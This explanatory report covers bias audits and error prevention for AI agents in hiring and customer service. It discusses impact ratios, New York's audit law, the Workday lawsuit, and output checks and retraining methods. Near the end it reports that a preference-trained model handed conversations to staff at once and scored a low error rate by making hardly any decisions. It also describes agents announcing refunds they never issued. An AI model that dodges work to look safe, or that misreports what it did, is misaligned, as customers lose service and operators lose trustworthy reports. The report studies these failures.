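A larger test of emergency care found clear differences for other attributes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, and more advanced scans for patients with high incomes. Young and Matthews also cite a triage study that found harmful changes in priority linked to homelessness, psychiatric history and drug use, but not to race. A hospital that tested only for bias by race and sex could miss these problems.

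In customer service, the evidence is more about answer quality than refunds. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. Rufus was more likely to give poor answers to questions in minority dialects of English, and typing errors made the problem worse. This evidence is valuable because Rufus is in live use. However, the audit used software to convert questions into dialect, so it shows bias against a style of writing and only indirectly against the people who use it.

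The online shop could test refunds in a similar way. It could take 500 past requests, have native and non-native speakers write the same facts in their own words, run both versions through the agent in a copy of its order system, and compare the refunds. The refund may rarely differ in clear cases like the cracked kettle, so the shop should also include requests where the agent has discretion, such as whether to add a $10 voucher as an apology.

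### Bias that identical cases can't reveal

Most of these audits use simplified cases. Bone and colleagues' profiles contain no free text, and Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 base cases per field. Real résumés are longer and messier, which might weaken the effect of a name or add signals that strengthen it.

Even with realistic cases, a paired test misses bias that works through differences in people's histories, because it keeps qualifications identical. Suppose an agent interviews 40% of applicants without a career break but only 20% of those with one, even when the break has no bearing on the job. If 20% of women and 5% of men have had a break, the agent interviews 36% of women and 39% of men. Changing the name on each résumé would reveal no gap, because the career break appears in both versions. The employer would find the gap only by comparing the outcomes of real applicants, for example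 through the impact ratio.

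## Measuring bias in real outcomes

The employer's agent penalises career breaks, and so interviews 36% of women and 39% of men. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, which here is 36 ÷ 39, or 0.92.

### The four-fifths rule

Suppose another employer's agent selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%). The impact ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline US regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disproportionate disadvantage for one group. The rule isn't the legal test for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

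The usual 95% interval for such a ratio is

ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)),

where a and b are the numbers selected from each group and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers who applied. Here it runs from 0.50 to 0.99. The interval excludes 1, so the gap is probably not chance, but it includes 0.8, so the employer can't tell whether the true ratio is below the threshold. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.63 to 0.78.

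The four-fifths rule can miss large differences in refusal rates when an agent approves nearly everyone. The shop's agent wrongly refuses 1% of native speakers and 11% of non-native speakers, so it approves 99% and 89%. Its impact ratio is 0.90, which satisfies the rule. An operator with high approval rates should therefore compare refusal rates as well.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

Equal selection rates are only one standard of fairness. An operator could instead want the agent to make errors equally often in each group, or its recommendations to be equally reliable for each group. Equal reliability is called equal calibration, and for a yes-or-no decision it requires at least that the same share of selected applicants be qualified in each group. An agent generally can't meet all three standards when groups differ in their base rates (here, the share of applicants who are qualified).

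Suppose 200 people apply from each of two groups, and 100 applicants in group A and 60 in group B are qualified. From group A, the agent selects 80 qualified and 20 unqualified people. It could treat group B in three ways:

| | Applicants selected | Qualified applicants selected | Unqualified applicants selected | Selected applicants who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
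| Group B, equal error rates | 38% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Group B, equal selection rates | 50% | 93% | 31% | 56% |
| Group B, equal calibration | 25% | 67% | 7% | 80% |

The conflict follows from two formulas. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified applicants selected and f the share of unqualified applicants selected, then

selection rate = f + p × (t − f),

share of selected applicants who are qualified = p × t ÷ selection rate.

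If t and f are the same for both groups but p differs, the selection rates can match only when t = f. The agent would then select qualified and unqualified people equally often, which makes it useless for telling them apart. Its recommendations can be equally reliable for both groups only when f = 0, meaning it never selects an unqualified person. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published proofs of closely related conflicts in 2016.

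The operator therefore has to choose, and the best choice depends on the decision. For refunds, the policy determines who is owed money, so equal error rates are a natural standard. In hiring, the employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed, and its measure of who is "qualified" may come from biased managers. Selection rates are easier to audit because they don't depend on that measure, but they can't show whether a gap is justified.

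### What New York employers have to publish

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also notify candidates and publish a summary of the audit that includes selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

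Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in reports posted by 31 organisations. The reports covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so companies that posted no audit haven't necessarily broken it. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios concerned race, alone or combined with sex.

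The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, which misrouted 75% of them. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Fines under the law can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

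### What an aggregate ratio hides

Even an audit that follows the law can miss bias. The law lets auditors pool data from several jobs and employers, which can hide a gap that exists in every one of them:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales assistant | 60 of 100 (60%) | 126 of 300 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Analyst | 60 of 300 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
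| Both | 120 of 400 (30%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 1.00 |

Women are selected at a lower rate than men for both jobs but at a higher rate overall, because most of them applied for the job that is easier to get. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its published audit contained. Several employers' audits of tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to report the same underlying results.

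For tools that score applicants, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top few. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions whose averages differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. The impact ratio for the lower-scoring group is 0.82 at the median but 0.60 among the top 5% of applicants. Gaps also accumulate over a hiring process. If a group has a ratio of 0.85 at each of three stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.85³, or 0.61.

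About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores at random, so readers can't learn anything about the tool from those scores.

### Missing data on applicants' groups

An employer can calculate an impact ratio only for people whose group it knows, and many applicants don't state their race or sex. This information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined. In several audits, it was missing for far more applicants than had provided it.

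The result in the earlier example could change substantially if there were also 60 applicants of unknown sex, 15 of whom the agent selected. If those 15 were all men and the 45 rejected applicants were all women, the impact ratio for women would be (42 ÷ 245) ÷ (75 ÷ 215), or 0.49 instead of 0.70. If the 15 were all women and the 45 were all men, women would have the higher selection rate, at 27% against 24%.

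Gerchick and colleagues made a similar worst-case calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. That figure assumes all the applicants whose group is unknown belong to a single group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Both calculations also allow for any number of the applicants of unknown group to have been selected. An employer would know the actual number and could calculate a narrower range.

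An employer could try to guess each person's group from a name or address, but wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. If the guesses were right for 80% of the men and 80% of the women in the original example, the group labeled as women would contain 160 women and 40 men and have a selection rate of 22.8%. The group labeled as men would have a rate of 28.2%. The impact ratio would appear to be 0.81, just above the threshold, when it is really 0.70. The distortion is worse for small groups. If the disadvantaged group made up only 10% of applicants, guesses with the same accuracy would give a ratio of 0.92.

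Guessing which group applicants belong to can also exaggerate the gap between groups. If an agent penalises distinctively Black names, a method that guesses race from names will mostly identify the Black applicants whom the agent penalises and miss those whom it treats normally. An employer can estimate these errors by asking a random sample of applicants which group they belong to, but people who refuse to answer may differ from those who agree.

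### Legal duties to test

Lawmakers have postponed or weakened several rules that would have made more operators test for bias. These are the main rules as of December 2026:

| Jurisdiction | Start date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | Developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, have to check their data for bias and achieve appropriate accuracy |
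| New York City | July 2023 | An annual bias audit of hiring and promotion tools |
| Illinois | 1 January 2026 | Employers may not use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, but the law prescribes no audit |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | Notices, explanations and human review, but no bias audit |

Amendments to the EU's AI Act caused the European delay. They took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date for systems such as hiring tools. The amendments may also make missing group data less of an obstacle because, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

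Colorado's 2024 law would have required operators to take reasonable care against discrimination and assess the effects of their systems every year. The state postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the replacement drops both duties. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the new law instead entitles people to an explanation within 30 days of an unfavourable decision on matters such as jobs or loans, and lets them request human review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay this law too.

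*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) includes Illinois in its overview of these state and local rules. A ban on discriminatory effects gives employers a reason to test even when no audit is required, because otherwise they may learn of a problem only when someone sues.

Federal enforcement has weakened. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop relying on disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Disparate impact is the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because it disadvantages a group, even unintentionally. Applicants can still use the theory in lawsuits.

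### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched of these lawsuits is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He and other applicants allege that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. One of the tools at issue compares an applicant's skills with those in the job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low".

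| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Mobley may notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who can then join the age claim |
| March 2026 | Job applicants may bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law |
| May 2026 | Workday doesn't have to hand over its bias-testing data or its customers' applicant data |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law may proceed |
| July 2026 | Workday may not appeal the age ruling before the case ends |

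The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applied a standard close to plausibility, and Workday can still ask the court to break up the group after both sides have gathered evidence. Judge Rita Lin found that everyone in the group shares the central question of whether the system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40, however much weight each employer gave to the recommendations. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. includes the latest reported ruling, which refused an early appeal.

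Workday told HR Dive (2026) that it doesn't train its recruiting tools to use or even identify race, age or disability, and that its products focus on human decision-making. Neither point rules out a disparate impact. A tool that marks down career breaks can disadvantage older or ill applicants without any data on their age or health, and people who review a model's recommendations can adopt its bias.

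The May 2026 ruling matters most for measurement because it limits the plaintiffs' access to two obvious sources of evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protects the bias tests because Workday's lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. They recommend that other companies structure their tests the same way, which may be prudent for the companies but would keep more test results from applicants and the public. The court also held that Workday doesn't control its customers' applicant data, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday.

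The June ruling could affect other vendors in California. The lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable under state law for its own part in hiring decisions, even if the applicants live outside California. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the alleged discrimination happened.

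### General models and a specialised hiring model

Employers can use a general model such as GPT-4o or a model trained specifically for hiring. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compares the gaps produced by nine general models with the gap produced by Match Score, a hiring model from the company Eightfold. All four authors work at Eightfold, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

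The researchers used about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. Software removed names and other personal details from the résumés, and each model scored how well the candidate fitted the job. The researchers counted a score at or above the model's median as a selection. They counted a candidate as successful if the candidate reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model scores a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, where guessing would give 0.50.

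| Model | Accuracy | Lowest impact ratio by gender | Lowest by race | Lowest by race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Match Score was the most accurate and had the highest ratios by race, though GPT-4o did better by gender. But the accuracy comparison may favour Match Score unfairly, because the data come from Eightfold's own bias audit and recruiters may have seen Match Score's ratings when they chose whom to interview. If they did, a high rating would have helped a candidate succeed, and Match Score's measured accuracy would partly reflect its influence on the outcome.

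Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that the gaps reflect bias inherent in the general models, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They don't report how many candidates in each racial group were successful, so some of the gaps could reflect differences in qualifications. The lowest ratio, GPT-4o's 0.774, also gives an incomplete picture. It compares Native American candidates with Asian candidates, who had the highest rate, and its margin of ±0.071 means the true ratio could be above 0.8. GPT-4o selected 65.9% of Black candidates and 68.5% of White candidates, a ratio of 0.96.

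The general models are now old, and the researchers gave them only one set of instructions. The study gives employers more reason to measure outcomes for their own applicants than to assume that specialised models are always fairer.

### AI interviews followed by human decisions

An agent can also influence hiring without choosing anyone. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters decided whom to hire based on the interview and a standardised test. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the applicants sought entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines, and the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions supplied the agent.

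AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still employed after 30 days by 17%, although professional recruiters had predicted worse results. These are relative increases, so if 10% of applicants got an offer after a human interview, about 11.2% would get one after an AI interview. The main effect was that more applicants were hired. Job starts and 30-day retention rose by almost the same percentage, so people who started work after an AI interview were about as likely to stay as those who started after a human interview.

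eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports some drawbacks. Technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review them. Still, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI.

Applicants also reported significantly less gender discrimination after AI interviews, according to *Do AI Interviews Actually Work?*, an article by the recruiting company FactoryFix. These reports measure how fair the process seemed to applicants, which could improve even if the gap in job offers between men and women stayed the same. The overall rise in offers doesn't show whether both groups benefited equally. Because people made every hiring decision, the experiment also can't show whether an agent would select applicants fairly.

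### Bias in live chat

A conversation usually has no selection rate, so an operator has to compare the content or quality of the answers. In 2024 OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT's answers depended on the user's name, which the system can remember from earlier chats. It submitted the same requests under different names and had a language model compare the answers. OpenAI found no difference in overall quality between names associated with different genders, races or ethnicities. When answers differed between names, fewer than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The study focused on English and used models that OpenAI has since replaced.

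In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI later estimated from a sample of live traffic that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias, such as presenting opinions as the model's own or covering only one side of an issue. That is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If 1% of responses concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political ones were biased. OpenAI also found moderate bias in answers to emotionally charged prompts, so the low overall rate partly reflects how rarely people send them. The estimate doesn't show whether some groups of users get worse answers.

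Public evidence on differences by language or dialect is thinner, and the dialect audit of Amazon's chatbot Rufus didn't use real customers' messages.

Operators could produce better evidence themselves, because their logs show which language a customer used even if the customer gives no personal details. The shop could have experts check 1,000 random conversations in each of two languages for errors. If they found 20 errors in one language and 40 in the other, the gap would be 2 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±1.5 points. The shop should compare similar requests, such as refunds for damaged goods, because customers who write in different languages may have different problems.

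## Preventing and repairing errors

An operator can prevent errors at several points between a customer's request and the agent's reply. When errors still get through, the operator can find and fix their causes. Operators usually introduce several measures at once, so there is often little evidence of how well any single one works.

### Retrieving the current policy

Grounding means requiring the agent to base its answers on retrieved documents or records instead of on what the model learned in training. In the kettle case, search software fetches the shop's refund page, and the agent reads that customers have 30 days. This prevents errors that come from relying on training, such as quoting the 14 days that another shop allows. Errors can still occur if the search returns the wrong page or the agent misreads the right one.

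Legal research was an early test of how much grounding helps. In 2023, LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Casetext and Thomson Reuters made similar claims about retrieval. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, though less often than GPT-4. Vendors have since changed these products, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution.

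In 2026, the best system that Das and colleagues tested on European data-protection law made few false claims, but a fifth of its long answers still contained at least one. The two studies used different systems, questions and definitions of an error, so comparing them doesn't show how much legal tools have improved.

An answer can also match its source exactly and still be wrong. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation doesn't make a legal claim reliable if the source comes from the wrong jurisdiction or date, or lacks the necessary authority. The shop has the same problem if its search returns last year's refund page. It can reduce the risk by storing an expiry date with every policy page and excluding expired pages from the search.

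Better search helps little if the agent misreads what it finds. In offline tests of T-Tech's referral-programme agent, a GPT-5.5 grader flagged answers that stated unsupported facts, distorted the evidence or broke a rule. Stoianov and colleagues replaced the agent's search results with the correct passages in 207 conversations that required the company's documents, and the share of flagged answers barely changed, from 8.3% to 8.2%. Giving GPT-5.5 the entire document collection had almost as little effect (17.5% to 17.1%).

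The types of error help explain this. In the main offline test, 8.0% of the T-Tech agent's answers distorted evidence it had been given, while only 0.8% drew on outside knowledge. For example, an agent might read that a status changes within 96 hours and tell the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours. T-Tech's collection has only twelve files, and search probably matters more in a larger one. But in Sierra's banking test, which has 698 documents, agents failed most tasks even when they received exactly the documents they needed.

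Search also can't find a rule that nobody has written down. T-Tech looked for such gaps by checking its staff's past replies to customers. A GPT-5.2 agent called Walker split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and searched the documents and customer records for support. About 2,190 claims lacked full support. Roughly 1,130 of these involved missing, incomplete or ambiguous customer data, 580 missing general rules, and 480 missing guidance on how to handle requests.

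Editors used Walker's reports to add missing rules, including the 96-hour rule. On 100 test examples, Walker found 90% of the gaps, but a third of its flags were wrong, so people had to review them before changing the documents.

### Written procedures

Unlike a policy, which states what customers are entitled to, a procedure lists the steps the agent should take, in order. Nubank rewrites its staff's procedures as numbered steps. When a bank card is missing, the agent retrieves the tracking data and asks questions that depend on the type of address, such as whether the building has a concierge. If the problem remains, the agent offers a replacement.

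Written steps make an agent less likely to skip a check or invent its own process, but the model still has to follow them. When Nubank tried GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.1, the agent answered without first looking up the customer's data. Gupta and colleagues explain that GPT-4.1 had inferred this step, while GPT-5 needed an explicit instruction. Adding one solved the problem. Operators should therefore retest their procedures whenever they change models.

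Better instructions can't always make up for a weak model. T-Tech had GPT-5.5 write 50 alternative sets of instructions for Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model with public weights. The best set reduced flagged answers from 68.6% to 58.6%, but the share of responses that addressed the customer's need also fell, from 89.0% to 84.8%. Training the same model reduced flagged answers to 8.6%.

### Moving fixed sequences into code

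Ordinary software can carry out a sequence of steps that never varies. For example, Gupta and colleagues describe a tool that checks both the carrier's tracking and the company's order system in a single call, so the model can't check them in the wrong order or lose the first result.

The shop could build its refund rules into the refund tool, which would reject any request outside the 30-day window. The agent then couldn't issue a late refund, however persuasive the customer was. It could still wrongly refuse a valid request, because the checks run only if the agent calls the tool.

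Software can also stop faulty tool calls. T-Tech's system rejects calls with invalid values and any third identical call. It sends the model the reason for a rejection so that the model can try again, but ends the run after two rejections in a row.

Code has its own risks. If a programmer counts the 30 days from the order date, the tool will give every customer the wrong deadline. Fixed sequences also work badly in situations their designers didn't foresee. T-Tech's older scripted bot took far more irrelevant actions than the agent that replaced it. Gupta and colleagues recommend using code for steps that require no judgment and leaving the rest to the model, which seems sensible.

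### Returning only the necessary fields

A raw order record can contain dozens of fields, including the order, dispatch and delivery dates. An agent that sees all three dates might count the refund period from the wrong one. Nubank's tools therefore return only the fields the agent needs. The shop's tool could go further and return "refundable for 18 more days", so the agent doesn't have to calculate anything.

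Limiting what a tool returns can also protect private information. T-Tech's records show the bonus for the customer who invited a friend, but the agent isn't allowed to tell the friend that amount, even if it's correct. If the tool withheld the amount whenever the friend was asking, the agent couldn't reveal it.

Returning too little leaves the agent unable to answer legitimate questions. The fields can also be wrong. In one of Keeta's refund conversations, the lookup tool kept returning the wrong order, and a shorter record of that order would not have helped. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many errors this measure prevents on its own.

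### Confirming an action

Before issuing a refund, the agent can state the item, the amount and the payment card, and ask the customer to agree. This catches misunderstandings, but a customer who doesn't know the policy can't tell whether the agent has applied it correctly. Customers may also agree without checking, as in the Keeta conversation where the customer clicked to confirm the wrong order.

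Nubank instructs its agent to confirm a refund only if the tool explicitly reports success. This is meant to stop the agent from announcing refunds it never issued, but the model can still break the instruction. Software that writes the confirmation from the tool's result would be more dependable.

A tool can also issue the $48 refund and then time out before reporting it. If the agent tries again, the customer could receive $96. Nubank therefore designs its tools so that repeating a call has no further effect, a property called idempotency. For example, the payment system can give each refund an identifier and ignore a second request with the same identifier. This prevents duplicate refunds, but not a single refund of the wrong amount.

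### Checking the reply before sending it

An operator can check a finished reply in three ways:

- **An entailment model** is a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It receives the refund page and a sentence from the reply, and estimates how likely it is that the page supports the sentence.
- **A model grader** reads the whole reply along with the documents, tool results and rules. It can also notice missing information, but it may share the agent's blind spots.
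- **Formal rules** are checks in ordinary software. The shop could block any reply that announces a refund unless the log contains a successful refund of the same amount.

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe a formal check for values that an agent copies from documents:

score = 0.30 × exact match + 0.40 × match beside the expected label + 0.15 × valid format + 0.15 × plausible amount.

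If an invoice lists a total of €1,234.56 and the agent copies it correctly, each part equals 1 and the score is 1.00. If the agent swaps two digits and writes €1,243.56, only the last two parts add to the score, which falls to 0.30. The system then sends the document to a person.

Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version of this matching on 2,700 answers from a public dataset in which people had marked unsupported statements. Stoianov and colleagues compared T-Tech's GPT-5.5 grader with human reviewers on 1,025 answers, counting an answer as wrong if at least one reviewer had flagged it. Neither paper states the false-alarm rate directly, but the other published figures determine it:

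| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Formal matching, all answers | 84% | 64% |
| Formal matching, texts written from data records | 95% | about 91% |
| GPT-5.5 grader, original human labels | 74% | 34% |
| GPT-5.5 grader, corrected human labels | 83% | 19% |

The second row looks much worse here than in the paper, where Răduță and colleagues call the matching a strong signal for this task. They rely on F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct. The matching has an F1 of 0.776, but flagging every answer would have scored about 0.78, because most of the answers were wrong.

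The last row reflects an audit of the 291 cases where T-Tech's grader and reviewers disagreed. In 40 of them, the grader found a real omission that the reviewers missed, and in 70, the reviewers objected to currency symbols that their own software had corrupted. The correction is reasonable, but the audit concentrated on disagreements, so it was unlikely to find errors that both the grader and the reviewers missed.

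A false-alarm rate of 19% is too high for automatic blocking, because the shop would hold back almost one in five correct replies. The rate also depends on the grader. GPT-5.5 flagged 8.6% of the final T-Tech agent's answers, while Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, flagged only 1.5% of the same answers.

An agent can check and revise its own draft instead of blocking it. When GPT-5.5 did this in T-Tech's tests, the share of flagged answers fell from 17.5% to 15.8%, but the share of responses that addressed the customer's need also fell, from 86.0% to 82.9%. The drop in flagged answers was small, perhaps because the model had to find its own mistakes.

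### The promise of "zero hallucination"

Răduță and colleagues describe a system from FlowX.AI, where they work. It combines retrieval, fixed workflows, reply checks, refusal when the evidence is weak, detailed logs and continuous monitoring. By "zero hallucination" they mean that no invented statement reaches the user "unseen, unflagged, or uncorrected", not that the model stops making things up. They can't guarantee even this, because they acknowledge among the system's limitations that some errors will still get through.

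One argument for using several checks is that an error has to get past all of them, so the share that escapes is the product of their miss rates. If one check misses 17% of errors and another misses 16%, only 2.7% would escape both, provided the checks miss errors independently. If they struggle with the same difficult cases, as many as 16% could escape. Using both checks also produces more false alarms. If they wrongly flag 19% and 64% of sound answers, independently of each other, together they flag 71%.

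Răduță and colleagues tested two of the six layers, and combining them did not show the hoped-for benefit. They measured how often each check gave a random wrong answer a higher risk score than a random sound one, where guessing would give 0.50. The formal matching scored 0.64, and two model graders scored about 0.85 and 0.84. Averaging the matching with either grader gave slightly lower scores than using that grader alone. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest combining the checks differently.

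Withholding the half of the answers with the lowest matching scores raised the share of sound answers from 65.1% to 76.0%, so 24% of the answers a user would have received still contained an unsupported statement. The answers came from old models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and a current agent would probably start with fewer errors. The matching may also work better on invoices, which this dataset doesn't include. But these results are far from zero hallucination. Even in the paper's invented insurance example, the hallucination rate falls only from 28% to 8%.

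### Finding the cause of an error

When an error gets through, the obvious response is to retrain the model, but the model may not be at fault. Keeta's CARE system therefore looks for the cause of every error that its inspection confirms. Jiang and colleagues distinguish five causes:

| Cause | Typical evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It repeats the mistake with the same input and working tools | Retrain the model |
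| Procedure or instructions | The text is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Rewrite the text |
| Tool or surrounding software | A request goes to the wrong place, or data formats don't match | Fix the software |
| Grader | The verdict lacks support, or reviewers disagree | Adjust the grader and discard the verdict |
| Infrastructure | A timeout, missing file or failed write | Restore the service |

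If Keeta retrained the model after every failure, the model could learn to work around a broken tool, and the tool would stay broken. To find the cause of a failure, CARE replays the conversation where possible and changes one component at a time. Suppose the shop's agent refuses the kettle refund after reading an outdated page. If it grants the refund when given the current page, the outdated page caused the error. When CARE can't isolate a cause, it records the cause as multiple or unknown.

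A frontier model from outside Keeta assigns the causes, so its mistakes can end up in the training data. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often it is right.

### Building a verified correction

CARE turns each error caused by the model into a training example:

1. It finds the first wrong decision in the conversation. If a tool failed earlier, the case goes to the engineers even if the model also made mistakes later, because by then the model was working from bad information.
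2. It cuts the conversation just before that decision and keeps exactly what the model could see at the time.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol writes the smallest possible correction, using the policy that applied at the time.
4. Software confirms that nothing else has changed. A separate verifier then checks that the model was really at fault and that the correction fixes the error, follows the policy and uses the tools properly.

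CARE discards everything after the first wrong decision because the later messages depend on that decision. A customer who had received the right answer would have replied differently.

The correction also can't use information that emerged later. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a tool reported only that an order was "not picked up", and the agent told the customer the food was still being prepared. The correction may remove that unsupported claim, but it can't add the order's true status if the agent had no way of knowing it, because that would teach the model to guess.

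### Retraining on the corrections

Ordinary fine-tuning would train the model to reproduce the text of each correction. Keeta uses a method called on-policy self-distillation instead. The model first writes its own new response to the shortened conversation. A frozen copy of the same model then reads that response, along with the diagnosis and the correction, and calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is at every point. Training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the better-informed copy. The loss at each point is

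loss = max(0, sum over v of q(v) × ln[q(v) ÷ p(v)]),

where p(v) is the model's probability for token v and q(v) is the copy's. The sum covers the copy's 32 most likely tokens.

Suppose the model gives "being" a probability of 70% and "not" 20% after the words "Your order is". The informed copy gives them 10% and 80%. These two tokens contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.7) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 0.91 to the loss, which training reduces by making "not" more likely. Where the two versions agree, the loss is close to zero, so training does little to change the model's behaviour.

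Jiang and colleagues compared this method with two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, starting from the same model and using the same corrections:

| Training method | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed-bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 95.2% | 4.11% |
| Imitate the correction | Not tested | Not tested |
| Prefer the correction to the original error | 15.1% | 1.88% |
| Self-distillation | 94.1% | 1.97% |

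Imitation training made the model call tools endlessly, so the researchers stopped after one trial case. Preference training made it hand conversations to staff in the first turn. The preference-trained model had the lowest confirmed-bad rate of all because it made hardly any decisions that could be wrong. A low error rate alone therefore doesn't show that a repair worked.

Jiang and colleagues blame the collapse on the small number of corrections, 280. Keeta had earlier used imitation successfully with about fifty times as much data. Their explanation is plausible, but smaller training steps might also have prevented the collapse, so the comparison doesn't prove that ordinary fine-tuning always fails on small datasets.

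### Results over five rounds

Keeta's aim was to replace GPT-5.4 with a cheaper model of its own, based on Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B. It first trained the new model on past conversations, then ran five rounds of inspection, correction and retraining:

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed-bad rate | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 points |
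| Round 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 |
| Round 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 |
| Round 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 |
| Round 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 |
| Round 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | |

These confirmed-bad rates come from the 559 simulated conversations, and Jiang and colleagues haven't yet measured how closely those resemble live ones. The live evidence is customer satisfaction, measured as the share of ratings with four or five stars. The small leads in the last two rounds could easily be due to chance (p = 0.85 and p = 0.47), so customers seem about as satisfied with the new model as with GPT-5.4.

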